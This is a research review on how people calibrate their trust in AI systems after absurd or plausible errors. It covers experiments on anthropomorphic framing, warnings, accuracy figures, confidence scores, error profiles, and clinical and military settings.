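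The researchers introduced the AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and example answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They introduced it to others as a "black box" and described it without any reference to human beings.

| Final choice | "Morgan" | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

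Users who gave "Morgan" every problem overtrusted the AI, which failed a third of the easy ones. Some users evidently keep relying on an AI despite repeated absurd mistakes if it also does well on problems that people find hard.

The evidence for better choices is weaker than the evidence for less overtrust. The table comes from a sample of 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 people also showed less full adoption with the black box, but people did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that sample had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so they described the problems as "grade school" and "high school" level for the second sample. Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the first results.

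People also expected less of the black box from the start, so general scepticism could explain some of the drop in full adoption. But the difference stayed at about 20 points after the researchers allowed for initial expectations. Participants' final estimates of the AI's performance on easy and hard problems tended to rise and fall together for "Morgan" but were uncorrelated for the black box, which suggests that people learned about the two kinds of problem separately when the AI seemed less human. The experiment can't show whether the name, the logo, the typing or the wording mattered most.

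### Does human difficulty predict AI failure?

How hard people find a school maths problem did not predict whether ChatGPT 3.5 would get it wrong. For the models of 2025 and 2026, difficulty for people seems to predict failure fairly well within one kind of task, but badly across different kinds.

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 puzzles of five types to people and to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They measured difficulty for people by how long a correct answer took, and for the models by how much text they generated while reasoning. Within a type, such as mazes, puzzles that took people longer also tended to take the models more reasoning, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72.

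Across all 100 puzzles, the relationship reversed, with correlations between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest type for people but the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest type for the models but easier than average for people. This evidence suggests that when an AI struggles with an easy maze, people have reason to doubt its answers to harder mazes but not its arithmetic.

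The models also agreed closely with each other (0.76 to 0.88), so a user who learns what is hard for one model learns something about the others. However, Wang and colleagues chose puzzles that people and models could both solve reliably. The study therefore measures effort, and the problems that take a model more effort aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

*CogToM* (2026) tests models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people see, believe and want. On most tasks, the models' average accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answer. But on one group of tasks, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time and the models averaged only 30% to 80%. On tasks about perception, the experts always agreed and the models scored below 30%. A user who assumed that models find the same tasks hard as people do would be roughly right about most of the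 test, but would badly overestimate the models on these tasks.

Nobody has yet measured the mismatch across a wide range of tasks. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a method in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of human scores. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the results across tasks. A model scores zero if it is better than people by the same margin on every task, or worse by the same margin on every task.

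In an example from Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a maths competition and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, which gives a jaggedness index of 1.50. The index fell to 0.91 for the next version, Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because its visual reasoning had improved. With only two tasks, the example illustrates the method but is weak evidence about Gemini as a whole. Morris and colleagues expect AI models to stay jagged, but they accept that jaggedness could be temporary.

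### Trust that goes out of date

A user's revised trust may be accurate on the day of the mistake but out of date a few months later. Gemini's score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 41% to 75% in one generation, passing the human average of 64%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that 62% of human attempts at the harder ARC-AGI-2 succeeded, while leading systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

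The change was even faster on ARC-AGI-3. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. A person who concluded in March that AI models can't do this kind of puzzle had excellent evidence, but that conclusion was no longer true within eight months.

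Developers probably fix famous failures fastest because they know about them. A weakness that one accountant discovers in how the system handles one kind of spreadsheet could last much longer. Updates can also make a system worse at something it used to do well, so trust can become too high without the user seeing any change.

Distrust left over from an older version of an AI does less harm when it is limited to certain tasks. Suppose a new version of the AI in the first example gets 97% of hard cases and 99.5% of easy ones right. With an even mix, a user who gives it every case is now right 98.25% of the time. A user who saw the old version make an absurd mistake, and so still does the easy cases by hand, is right 98% of the time, only 0.25 percentage points less. A user who gave up on the AI altogether is still right 84.5% of the time.

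### Mistakes that pass for right answers

Plausible errors create the opposite danger, because a user who doesn't notice them has no reason to lower their trust, even if it is far too high. In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, people accepted most of the wrong labels on the impossible sentences. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment in which people couldn't tell AI answers to medical questions from doctors' answers, and rated the AI's low-accuracy answers about the same as the doctors'.

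Impressive successes add to the problem. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see an AI do something brilliant may overestimate how well it does everything else.

An absurd mistake can therefore be a useful warning, though it may make users wary of the wrong tasks. Suppose a user checks 200 answers from the AI in the first example, 100 to easy questions and 100 to hard ones. The AI makes 15 mistakes on the easy questions and 10 on the hard ones. The user spots 12 of the easy mistakes and 3 of the hard ones, and concludes that the AI is right 88% of the time on easy questions and 97% on hard ones. The true figures are 85% and 90%. The user is only slightly too confident about the easy questions, where the AI's mistakes look silly, but much too confident about the hard ones.

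This complicates the case for removing absurd mistakes first. In an interview for MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggests that when training a model, developers could consider how much each kind of mistake damages trust. Users would then be less likely to reject a good system over a silly error. But suppose the company fixes all 15 easy mistakes and none of the hard ones. Accuracy rises from 87.5% to 95%, and the user, who still spots 3 of the 10 hard mistakes, thinks it is 98.5%. If they keep checking, they miss 7 mistakes, down from 10 before the fix. If they decide such a good system no longer needs checking, they miss all 10, as many as before.

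## Does telling users how a system fails change when they rely on it?

Warnings and accuracy figures have had small or inconsistent effects on when people rely on an AI. Confidence scores affect which answers people accept, and explanations of errors can restore unwarranted trust. Describing the cases a system gets wrong should help most, because users can check those cases and accept the rest, but there is little evidence yet that it works.

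### What an error profile adds

Suppose an AI tool reads 1,000 receipts a month for a bookkeeper and gets 95% of them right, so it makes 50 errors. A tenth of the receipts are handwritten, and the tool gets only 70% of those right. It therefore makes 30 errors on the 100 handwritten receipts and 20 on the 900 printed ones, where it is right about 98% of the time. The company that makes the tool could tell the bookkeeper about these errors in five ways:

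| Kind of disclosure | Example | Errors she finds by checking 100 receipts |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "The tool can make mistakes" | 5 |
| Overall accuracy | "The tool is right 95% of the time" | 5 |
| Confidence score | A percentage beside each answer | 5 if the scores are useless, 50 if they are perfect |
| Explanation of errors | "The tool learned mostly from printed receipts" | 30, if she works out that handwriting is the problem |
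| Error profile | "The tool misreads 30% of handwritten receipts and 2% of printed ones" | 30 |

A general warning or an overall figure gives her no reason to check one receipt rather than another, and 100 random checks find 5 errors on average. With the error profile, she checks the handwritten receipts and finds 30 errors, three-fifths of the total. Random checks would take 600 receipts, on average, to find that many.

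Based on the overall figure, she might decide not to check anything. Suppose a check takes one minute and a missed error takes ten minutes to fix later. An average receipt has a 5% chance of being wrong, so checking it saves half a minute of later work, which is less time than the check takes. If she checks nothing, she spends 500 minutes a month fixing errors. But checking a handwritten receipt saves three minutes of later work on average. If she checks only those, she spends 100 minutes checking and 200 minutes fixing the errors she misses, or 300 minutes in all.

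She doesn't have to recognise the weak cases perfectly. If she picks out 80% of the handwritten receipts and mistakes 5% of the printed ones for handwritten, she still finds about 25 errors in 125 checks. But the profile would be useless if the tool's errors had nothing in common that she could see.

Disclosure makes reliance more selective if users reject more of a system's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. If they reject more of both, they are only relying on the system less. For example, if a tool is right 95% of the time, a bookkeeper who responds to a warning by redoing a random tenth of its work would redo about 95 right answers for every 5 wrong ones.

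### General warnings

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in a mock medical task. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells, and the right diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. For the first 60 pictures, they also saw an AI's recommendation. It was right for 50 pictures and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same 60/40 split in favour of one colour. The researchers then switched the AI off, and participants diagnosed 25 more pictures alone.

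In the second of three experiments, all 198 participants read that AI systems can help reduce human error. Half also read that these systems can make biased or wrong recommendations. The third experiment repeated this with 165 people and added a group of 78 who never had the AI's help. The first experiment, with 175 students, tested accuracy figures instead of a general warning. The table gives the share of mistakes participants made on the kind of picture the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two groups.

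| Experiment | What participants read or had | Mistakes with the AI on | Mistakes with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% of the recommendations … are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations … are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
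| 3 | General warning, but no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

The general warning reduced mistakes considerably in the second experiment but barely helped in the third while the AI was on. On pictures where the AI's recommendation was wrong, people who saw it made mistakes about a third of the time, with or without a warning, compared with 4% for people who worked alone.

Vicente and Matute think the warning still gave some protection in the third experiment after the AI was turned off. Warned participants then did about as well as people who had never used the AI, while unwarned participants did significantly worse than those people. But the evidence for this protection is weak, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

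Where the warning did work, it seems to have made people more selective. In the second experiment, the AI was right about the pictures with the opposite 40/60 split, and warned and unwarned participants both got about 6% of those wrong. People without the AI got 13% of them wrong in the third experiment, so warned participants were probably still benefiting from the AI's good advice. The remaining pictures are less informative because they were so easy that ignoring the AI would barely have reduced participants' accuracy.

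*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) found no benefit from a stronger warning. Its 131 participants sorted pictures into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice supposedly from an AI. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. The advice started at about 90% accuracy, got worse in steps until it was right less than half the time, and then recovered.

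The researchers told all participants that the AI was good at the task but could make some errors. They also told 61 of them that these errors "can be very obvious to humans", and that human intuition was a useful guide even to the less obvious ones. They advised this group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The warned participants accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% in the other group, and 85% of the right advice, compared with 86%. An analysis that adjusted for how well each person had done alone found that the warned group gained slightly less from right advice and was not reliably better at resisting wrong advice. If the warning had any effect, it slightly reduced reliance.

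The two tasks differed in whether people could tell when the AI was wrong, and telling people to watch for obvious errors is little use if the errors aren't obvious to them. In the tissue task, they could look at the cells and see which colour was more common. In Peters and Scharlau's task, participants' average score in the first session corresponds to getting about two-thirds of the pictures right. The researchers also chose the AI's errors at random, so it was no more likely to be wrong about one kind of picture than another.

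When people see the warning may also matter. Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers that chatbots display, and they describe two studies of such disclaimers. Metzger and colleagues found that a disclaimer before the conversation did not change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers. Bo and colleagues found that a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout reduced over-reliance.

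### Accuracy figures

In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people who read "20% wrong" made fewer mistakes on average than people who read "80% correct", but the difference was nowhere near significant. The only significant difference between groups was that, in the second half of the pictures with AI advice, people who read "20% wrong" did better than people who saw no figure. Vicente and Matute still conclude from this experiment that companies should emphasise a system's risk of error rather than its accuracy. They report that earlier experiments by Kim and Song also found no difference between the two wordings. In those experiments, people who saw either figure trusted the AI less and followed it less often than people who saw no figure.

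Participants' estimates of the AI's error rate don't explain who followed its bad advice. The AI was wrong 16.7% of the time. On average, people who had seen no figure estimated 22%, people who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and people who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%. The group that had seen no figure was the most accurate but followed the most bad advice, so people can know roughly how often a system is wrong and still accept its wrong answers. The 35% average may be misleading, because answers in that group varied a lot and some people may have entered the AI's accuracy instead of its error rate.

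Accuracy figures had even less effect on people guessing ages from photographs. Kovach and colleagues told half their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, better than most people but worse than the best. They told the other half nothing about its accuracy. Afterwards, the informed group estimated that the AI had been right 68% of the time, and the uninformed group 67%. Individual estimates in the informed group were somewhat closer to the truth, off by an average of 14 points compared with 18.

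Both groups responded to the AI's recommendations in much the same way, and their final answers were about equally accurate. Overall, they were right 66% of the time, about 10 points below the AI's accuracy. Most participants would have done better by relying on the AI more, but the accuracy figure did not lead them to, and there is no sign that it made them more selective.

Kovach and colleagues also gave the informed group more detailed figures beside each recommendation. When a person was over 21, the AI got it right about 83% of the time, and when a person was under 21, about 70% of the time. These figures are hard to use because they depend on the person's real age, which is what participants were trying to guess. They needed to know how often each recommendation was right:

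| The AI's recommendation | Faces | Right | Accuracy | Informed group's estimate | Uninformed group's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More likely Over 21" | 90 | 66 | 73% | 71% | 65% |
| "More likely Under 21" | 70 | 56 | 80% | 62% | 58% |

The AI was more reliable when it recommended "under 21", but both groups believed the opposite. The figures of 83% and 70% could easily have reinforced that mistake. Participants couldn't have calculated the right numbers, because the researchers hadn't told them that half the people in the photographs were over 21. A useful error profile has to be based on something the user can see, such as the AI's answer or the kind of case.

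### Confidence scores

Confidence scores have an advantage over a single accuracy figure because users can see a score for each answer before deciding whether to accept it. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested such scores with 41 students. Each student saw a simulated radar image for one second, read how confident an automated aid was that the image contained an enemy target, and then decided whether one was there. The scores were accurate. Targets appeared in 75% of the images when the aid was 75% confident, in 50% when it was 50% confident, and in 25% when it was 25% confident.

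The students' answers followed the scores closely. With clear images, they reported a target on about 18 of 24 images when the aid was 75% confident, 13 when it was 50% confident and 8 when it was 25% confident. But they also reported more targets that weren't there when the aid was more confident. When an image had no target, they reported one 63% of the time at 75% confidence and 26% of the time at 25% confidence, compared with 36% without the aid.

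Spain and Bliss compare these false alarms to automation bias, following an automated system's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. That is too harsh as a general judgement. If three-quarters of the images contain a target, it is sensible to report one when in doubt, because this finds more targets even though it also causes some false alarms.

The number of images the students got right is a better test. At 75% confidence, their averages imply about 17 correct answers out of 24, and they would have got 18 by reporting a target every time. At 25% confidence, they again got about 17 right, and would have got 18 by never reporting a target. The confidence scores made the students' reliance more selective, but the students would have done slightly better by ignoring the images and following the scores completely.

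The aid's reputation also affected how much weight students gave its confidence scores. Spain and Bliss described the aid to some students as highly advanced and to others as obsolete, although its advice was equally good. With poor-quality images, students reported a target on 20 of 24 images when the "advanced" aid gave a confidence score of 75%, compared with 18 when the "obsolete" aid gave the same score. If an absurd mistake damages a system's reputation in a similar way, users may discount its confidence scores even when the scores are accurate.

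Whether confidence scores help also depends on how well they match the tool's accuracy. If the receipt tool reported 99% confidence for every handwritten receipt it misread, the bookkeeper would check the printed ones instead and find fewer errors than by checking at random. Confident errors also reduce users' later trust, as they did in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game.

### Explanations of why errors occur

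Telling people why a system might err can make them rely on it more. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid didn't deserve the trust.

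The explanation made people rely on the aid more, whether or not the aid was reliable. This corrected an overreaction to a reliable aid's errors, but it also encouraged people to follow bad advice from an unreliable one. A company that truthfully explains its product's mistakes to win customers' forgiveness could therefore leave them worse off.

The likely reason is that users can learn why a system errs without learning how often it does. A bookkeeper who hears that a tool "learned mostly from printed receipts" may feel that she understands it and stop worrying about its errors, even though the explanation would be true whether the tool misread 3% of handwritten receipts or 30%.

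An explanation can help users predict roughly when a system will fail if it points to something they can recognise. A parent who knows that the chatbot Dewey matches each question to a prepared list can guess that an unusual question is more likely to get a strange reply, and could then rephrase it or look elsewhere. Hearing only that "language is complicated" might make the parent more forgiving of the strange reply without helping them avoid the next one.

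Explaining a system's errors also differs from explaining its individual answers, such as by listing the features that led an AI to call a scan abnormal. A review by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, found that explanations of individual answers made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

### Descriptions of the cases a system gets wrong

Researchers have worked for several years on teaching people where an AI fails. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argued that people and AI often do best together when each knows how and when to complement the other. They focused on whether people understand when the AI errs, which they called its "error boundary". Cabrera and colleagues later worked on giving people descriptions of an AI's behaviour, and Mozannar and colleagues built a method for finding an AI's weak spots, describing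 them in words and teaching them to users.

Mozannar and colleagues' teaching method helped people classify images more accurately with an AI's help. It did not improve the accuracy of people who used the language model GPT-3.5 to help them answer questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out why. They start from people's tendency to judge a language model as they would a human, assuming that if it can write poems, it won't get simple arithmetic wrong. Teaching could correct that assumption only if the model's errors form patterns, someone can describe those patterns accurately, and users can apply the descriptions.

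To decide whether a pattern is worth teaching, Stringham and colleagues use two measures:

coverage = the model's errors in the group ÷ all of its errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

For the receipt tool, handwriting has a coverage of 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, and an error ratio of 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one in three wrong. Handwriting would just miss that cut-off, even though checking it finds most of the tool's errors. They say the right cut-off depends on the setting and could be much lower in medicine.

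Using this cut-off, they looked for patterns in 4,900 school maths problems grouped by the skill each one requires. GPT-3.5 had five groups worth teaching users about, which contained 38% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which contained 11% of its errors, so learning that pattern would not warn a user about the other 89%.

Both models are very old. If the same thing happens with newer ones, error profiles will become less useful as models improve, because the remaining errors will be harder to group. Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions provides more encouraging recent evidence. Most of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a warning about pictures would have high coverage. But its error ratio would probably be low for the best models, since they answer nearly all of the exam correctly. Users would have to check many right answers to find each wrong one.

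The descriptions were another problem. Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could find error patterns that the researchers already knew about. Another language model rated how well each description matched the known pattern, from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings agreed closely with a person's. Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged more than 3.25 on any set of errors. Stringham and colleagues judged that a description rated 3 often leaves out something important and can mislead. Giving GPT-4o all the failed questions and asking what they had in common worked better on five of seven sets, with a best average of 4.47.

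Stringham and colleagues also question Mozannar and colleagues' measure of success, which was how many questions people got right with the model's help. A person can correctly recognise that the model is likely to fail and still not know the answer. In a set of 12 four-option questions from a group that just meets the cut-off, the model gets 8 right and 4 wrong. A user who learns this weak spot, follows the advice not to use the model there and has to guess gets 3 right on average, while someone who trusts the model blindly gets 8.

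This limit applies to error profiles in general. At that cut-off, avoiding the AI improves accuracy only if the user, a colleague or another tool can get more than two-thirds of the cases right. The bookkeeper can read handwriting, so the profile helps her. Someone who uses an AI to translate a language they don't know may learn that it handles legal terms badly, but they can't fix the translation without help.

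Stringham and colleagues tested whether people could predict when GPT-3.5 would fail. Twenty participants said whether they would use the model for each of 20 MMLU questions. They then studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, taken from Mozannar and colleagues' study, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average gain was large and statistically significant. People without graduate-level training in computer science gained an average of 20 percentage points, and the others gained 11.

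The gain was very uneven:

| Questions | Accuracy before teaching | Accuracy after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that matched no taught weakness | 0% | 63% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions named nearly all the subjects on which people improved. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied a description to questions it didn't fit. Recognising a case the system handles badly can evidently be much harder than telling handwriting from print, and a vague description can make people worse at it.

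These results are promising, but they don't establish that the teaching made people more selective. No group judged the questions twice without any teaching. People also improved a great deal on questions that matched none of the taught weaknesses, so part of the gain may come from a general change in their willingness to use the model. Participants also said what they would do without having to answer the questions or accept the consequences.

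The participants were also an unusual group, doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Stringham and colleagues had first tried recruiting online workers, but in a pilot with six of them, some gave nonsensical reasons for their choices, and the researchers were confident that only two had understood the task. Ordinary users would probably give a list of a chatbot's weaknesses even less attention.

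*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, notes that little earlier work has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect how well people and AI perform together. Without such comparisons, it is hard to know which patterns users could learn from experience and which a company would have to point out.

### Disclosure before and after an absurd error

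None of these experiments compared the effect of disclosure on absurd errors with its effect on plausible ones. Vicente and Matute's last two experiments come closest to testing a warning before an absurd error. People working alone got only 4% of the relevant pictures wrong, so the AI was failing at a task people find very easy. But few people would laugh at an AI for misjudging the colour of some cells, and the task allowed only one wrong answer.

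Unwarned participants accepted many wrong recommendations on a task they could easily do themselves, so the results give no reason to assume that people will catch absurd errors before they do harm. The general warning clearly helped in only one of the two experiments. Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of the first ten pictures so that participants wouldn't form a bad first impression. A user who sees an absurd error straight away might become careful without a warning.

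Peters and Scharlau told participants that the AI's errors could be very obvious, which is the closest thing to a warning about absurd errors. But they didn't select the errors for being obvious, so their experiment can't show how people react to an absurd error after being warned about it.

Showing users an error profile first will probably limit the loss of trust after an absurd error. Suppose the receipt tool reads a handwritten $7 coffee as a $700 sofa. A bookkeeper who knows nothing about its weaknesses may conclude that it can't be trusted with any receipt. But if she already expects it to misread about 30 handwritten receipts a month, one more gives her no reason to trust it less on printed ones, so she can keep using it for those, where it is most useful.

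The same profile might work less well after the error, because she could take it for an excuse. Or it might restore her trust even in a tool that is also bad at printed receipts, much as Dzindolet and colleagues' explanations restored unwarranted trust. A good test would show everyone the same absurd error, give some people an accurate profile before it, some the same profile after it and others no profile, and then let them all choose which receipts to check. It would need one tool that is reliable on printed receipts and one that isn't. If the profile makes people more selective, those with the reliable tool should check mainly the handwritten receipts, while those with the unreliable one should check the printed ones too.

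## Do the findings hold in medicine and defence?

The findings hold only partly. Clinicians seem to lose trust quickly when an AI's reasoning makes no sense to them, but they often accept wrong advice that looks sensible. Among people who imagined working for the military, one severe mistake lowered trust most when it came last. None of these studies gave professionals absurd and plausible mistakes that were equally harmful, so they can't show whether absurdity itself lowers trust more when errors have serious consequences.

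### One severe mistake in 14 images

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) recruited 364 people online for *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. Some imagined being military operators looking for security risks, and others imagined being social media moderators protecting teenagers from harmful images. Participants needed no training in either job.

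Each participant saw 14 images with an AI's label for each, said whether they agreed, and then saw the correct label. Most participants saw one wrong label. It was always a false alarm, in which the AI flagged something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was either severe or minor, and it came first, last or at a random point. Other participants saw no mistakes. Everyone then answered questions about their trust in the AI, which gave these averages on a five-point scale:

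| When the mistake came | Severe mistake | Minor mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| At a random point | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No mistake | 3.40 | 3.26 |

A minor mistake barely reduced trust, whenever it came. A severe mistake at the end lowered trust by about 0.7 points compared with no mistake. The two groups in the bottom row differ by 0.14 points even though neither saw a mistake, which gives a rough idea of how much of these differences could be chance.

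The AI got 13 of 14 images right whether its mistake came first or last, so the order shouldn't matter to someone judging its overall record. Under the delta rule, which gives recent results more weight, someone who starts at 90% with a learning rate of 0.1 ends at 95% after an early mistake and 88% after a late one. One participant who saw the mistake first said the AI went from a bad tool to a "surprisingly really good AI tool". The delta rule can't be the whole explanation, though, because it predicts the same pattern for minor mistakes, and there was no sign of that pattern.

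Freel and colleagues conclude that high stakes make severe errors more damaging. In the military setting, a severe mistake at the end lowered trust significantly, by 0.85 points compared with no mistake. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points and not significant. However, the researchers found no significant evidence that the setting changed the effect of severity and timing (p = 0.58). With about 23 people in each of the 16 groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, but the results don't establish that military users are less forgiving.

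### Why severity is not absurdity

To decide which mistakes were severe, Freel and colleagues asked 117 other people to rate 30 candidate mistakes as "highly severe" or "not severe". They didn't ask whether a person could have made the same mistake, so the ratings don't measure absurdity.

Some of the severe mistakes may also have been absurd. One participant complained that the AI's error could have cost lives "in a scenario where a human would not have made that mistake". If the severe mistakes looked sillier than the minor ones, absurdity could explain part of the difference in trust, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of severity.

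The survey's wording is another problem. Freel and colleagues print a sample of the feedback participants read, which describes the AI's error as "a very minor misclassification". If the feedback on the real images was similar, participants were partly reacting to the researchers' opinion of the mistake. Three of the 12 trust questions also asked about risk, caution and negative consequences. A severe mistake could change those answers even if participants thought the AI was as accurate as before.

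### Frequent misses and false alarms

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, studied errors that were frequent rather than absurd. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions but was prone either to misses (failures to warn) or to false alarms. Earlier studies had found that people respond differently to the two kinds of error, but this may have been because one was easier to notice, so Jackson and colleagues made them equally noticeable.

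Trust fell by similar amounts after both kinds of error. We would expect this if people mostly react to the errors they notice, but the experiment didn't compare easy tasks with hard ones.

Participants' behaviour depended on which kind of error their aid tended to make, a difference between the two groups that did not appear in their trust ratings. They were more likely to act on a warning from the aid that tended to miss collisions, and more likely to leave the drones alone when the aid that tended to give false alarms was silent. Both responses make sense, because a warning deserves attention if the aid rarely gives false alarms, and silence is reassuring if the aid rarely misses a collision.

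Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, notes that previous experiments had unrealistically high error rates of about 30%. This limits what they can show about absurd mistakes in real work. A user who sees three errors in every ten cases soon learns to expect them. An operator whose system fails once a year may be much more shocked by the failure, or may miss it because they stopped checking months ago.

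Some professional tools make frequent errors. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists about an AI tool that flags possible bleeding inside the skull. Only 12 agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 thought the extra time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits.

Even an accurate tool can have this problem when the condition is rare. Suppose 40 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. A tool that catches 90% of the bleeds and gives a false alarm on 5% of the other scans will raise 36 correct alarms and 48 false ones. It classifies about 95% of the scans correctly, but a radiologist who opens the flagged scans will find no bleed in more than half of them.

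About half of the radiologists (33) said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it disagreed. If they act on that view, the tool can hardly ever correct their mistakes. But the survey recorded opinions, so it doesn't show how often they dismissed a correct alarm.

### Output that makes no sense to a clinician

The closest evidence on absurd errors in medicine comes from *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of clinicians in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics. The AI showed them the evidence behind its assessments, and being able to check it made them more confident in their diagnoses. But checking also exposed hallucinations and cases where the AI had weighted a piece of patient data illogically. These errors caused what the researchers call "immediate, catastrophic drops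 in trust".

The clinicians could learn from an AI that contradicted them if its reasons were medically plausible. They dismissed new insights as quirks of the algorithm when the reasons weren't grounded in standard medical logic or outside evidence. This is usually sensible, but it could also lead them to reject a correct finding that nobody had explained well.

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors assessed the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, and ranked its final answer against two others by how willing they were to rely on it. In 50 cases, they rejected o3's reasoning because it was circular or contained hallucinations, and they ranked its answer second or third in 49 of those (98%). When they preferred its reasoning, they ranked its answer second or third in 112 of 265 cases (42%).

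This is a large difference, but absurd reasoning may not have caused all of it. A model that reasons in circles is also more likely to reach a bad conclusion, and the doctors could see the conclusion. A better test would give every doctor the same correct answer, with sound reasoning for some and circular reasoning for others.

Expertise also changes which errors look absurd. Suppose an AI recommends a normal dose of a drug for a patient whose kidneys have failed. Most people would see nothing wrong, so by the usual measure of human difficulty the error is plausible. But if every nephrologist knows the dose is dangerous, the error is absurd to them. Studies of professionals should therefore measure how many people in the same profession would get the task wrong. By that measure, specialists will see more absurd errors than the public would in the same system.

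### Wrong advice that looks sensible

Training in AI doesn't fully protect doctors from plausible errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors worked through invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the doctors used ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse. The errors were severe, and the trial was motivated by concern that ChatGPT can make errors sound plausible.

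Experience seems to help more. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on the standard scale of how suspicious it looks, and the radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good reputation, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

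| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, though they still got most of those mammograms wrong. The suggestions were wrong often enough to matter, but the review has no ratings of how absurd they were.

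Clinicians can also distrust a recommendation and accept it anyway. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and 9 doctors to judge an AI's advice on 21 invented cases. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right. The AI got the first four cases right and the next two wrong, and it was wrong in 11 of the 21 overall. The researchers didn't measure how absurd or severe the errors were.

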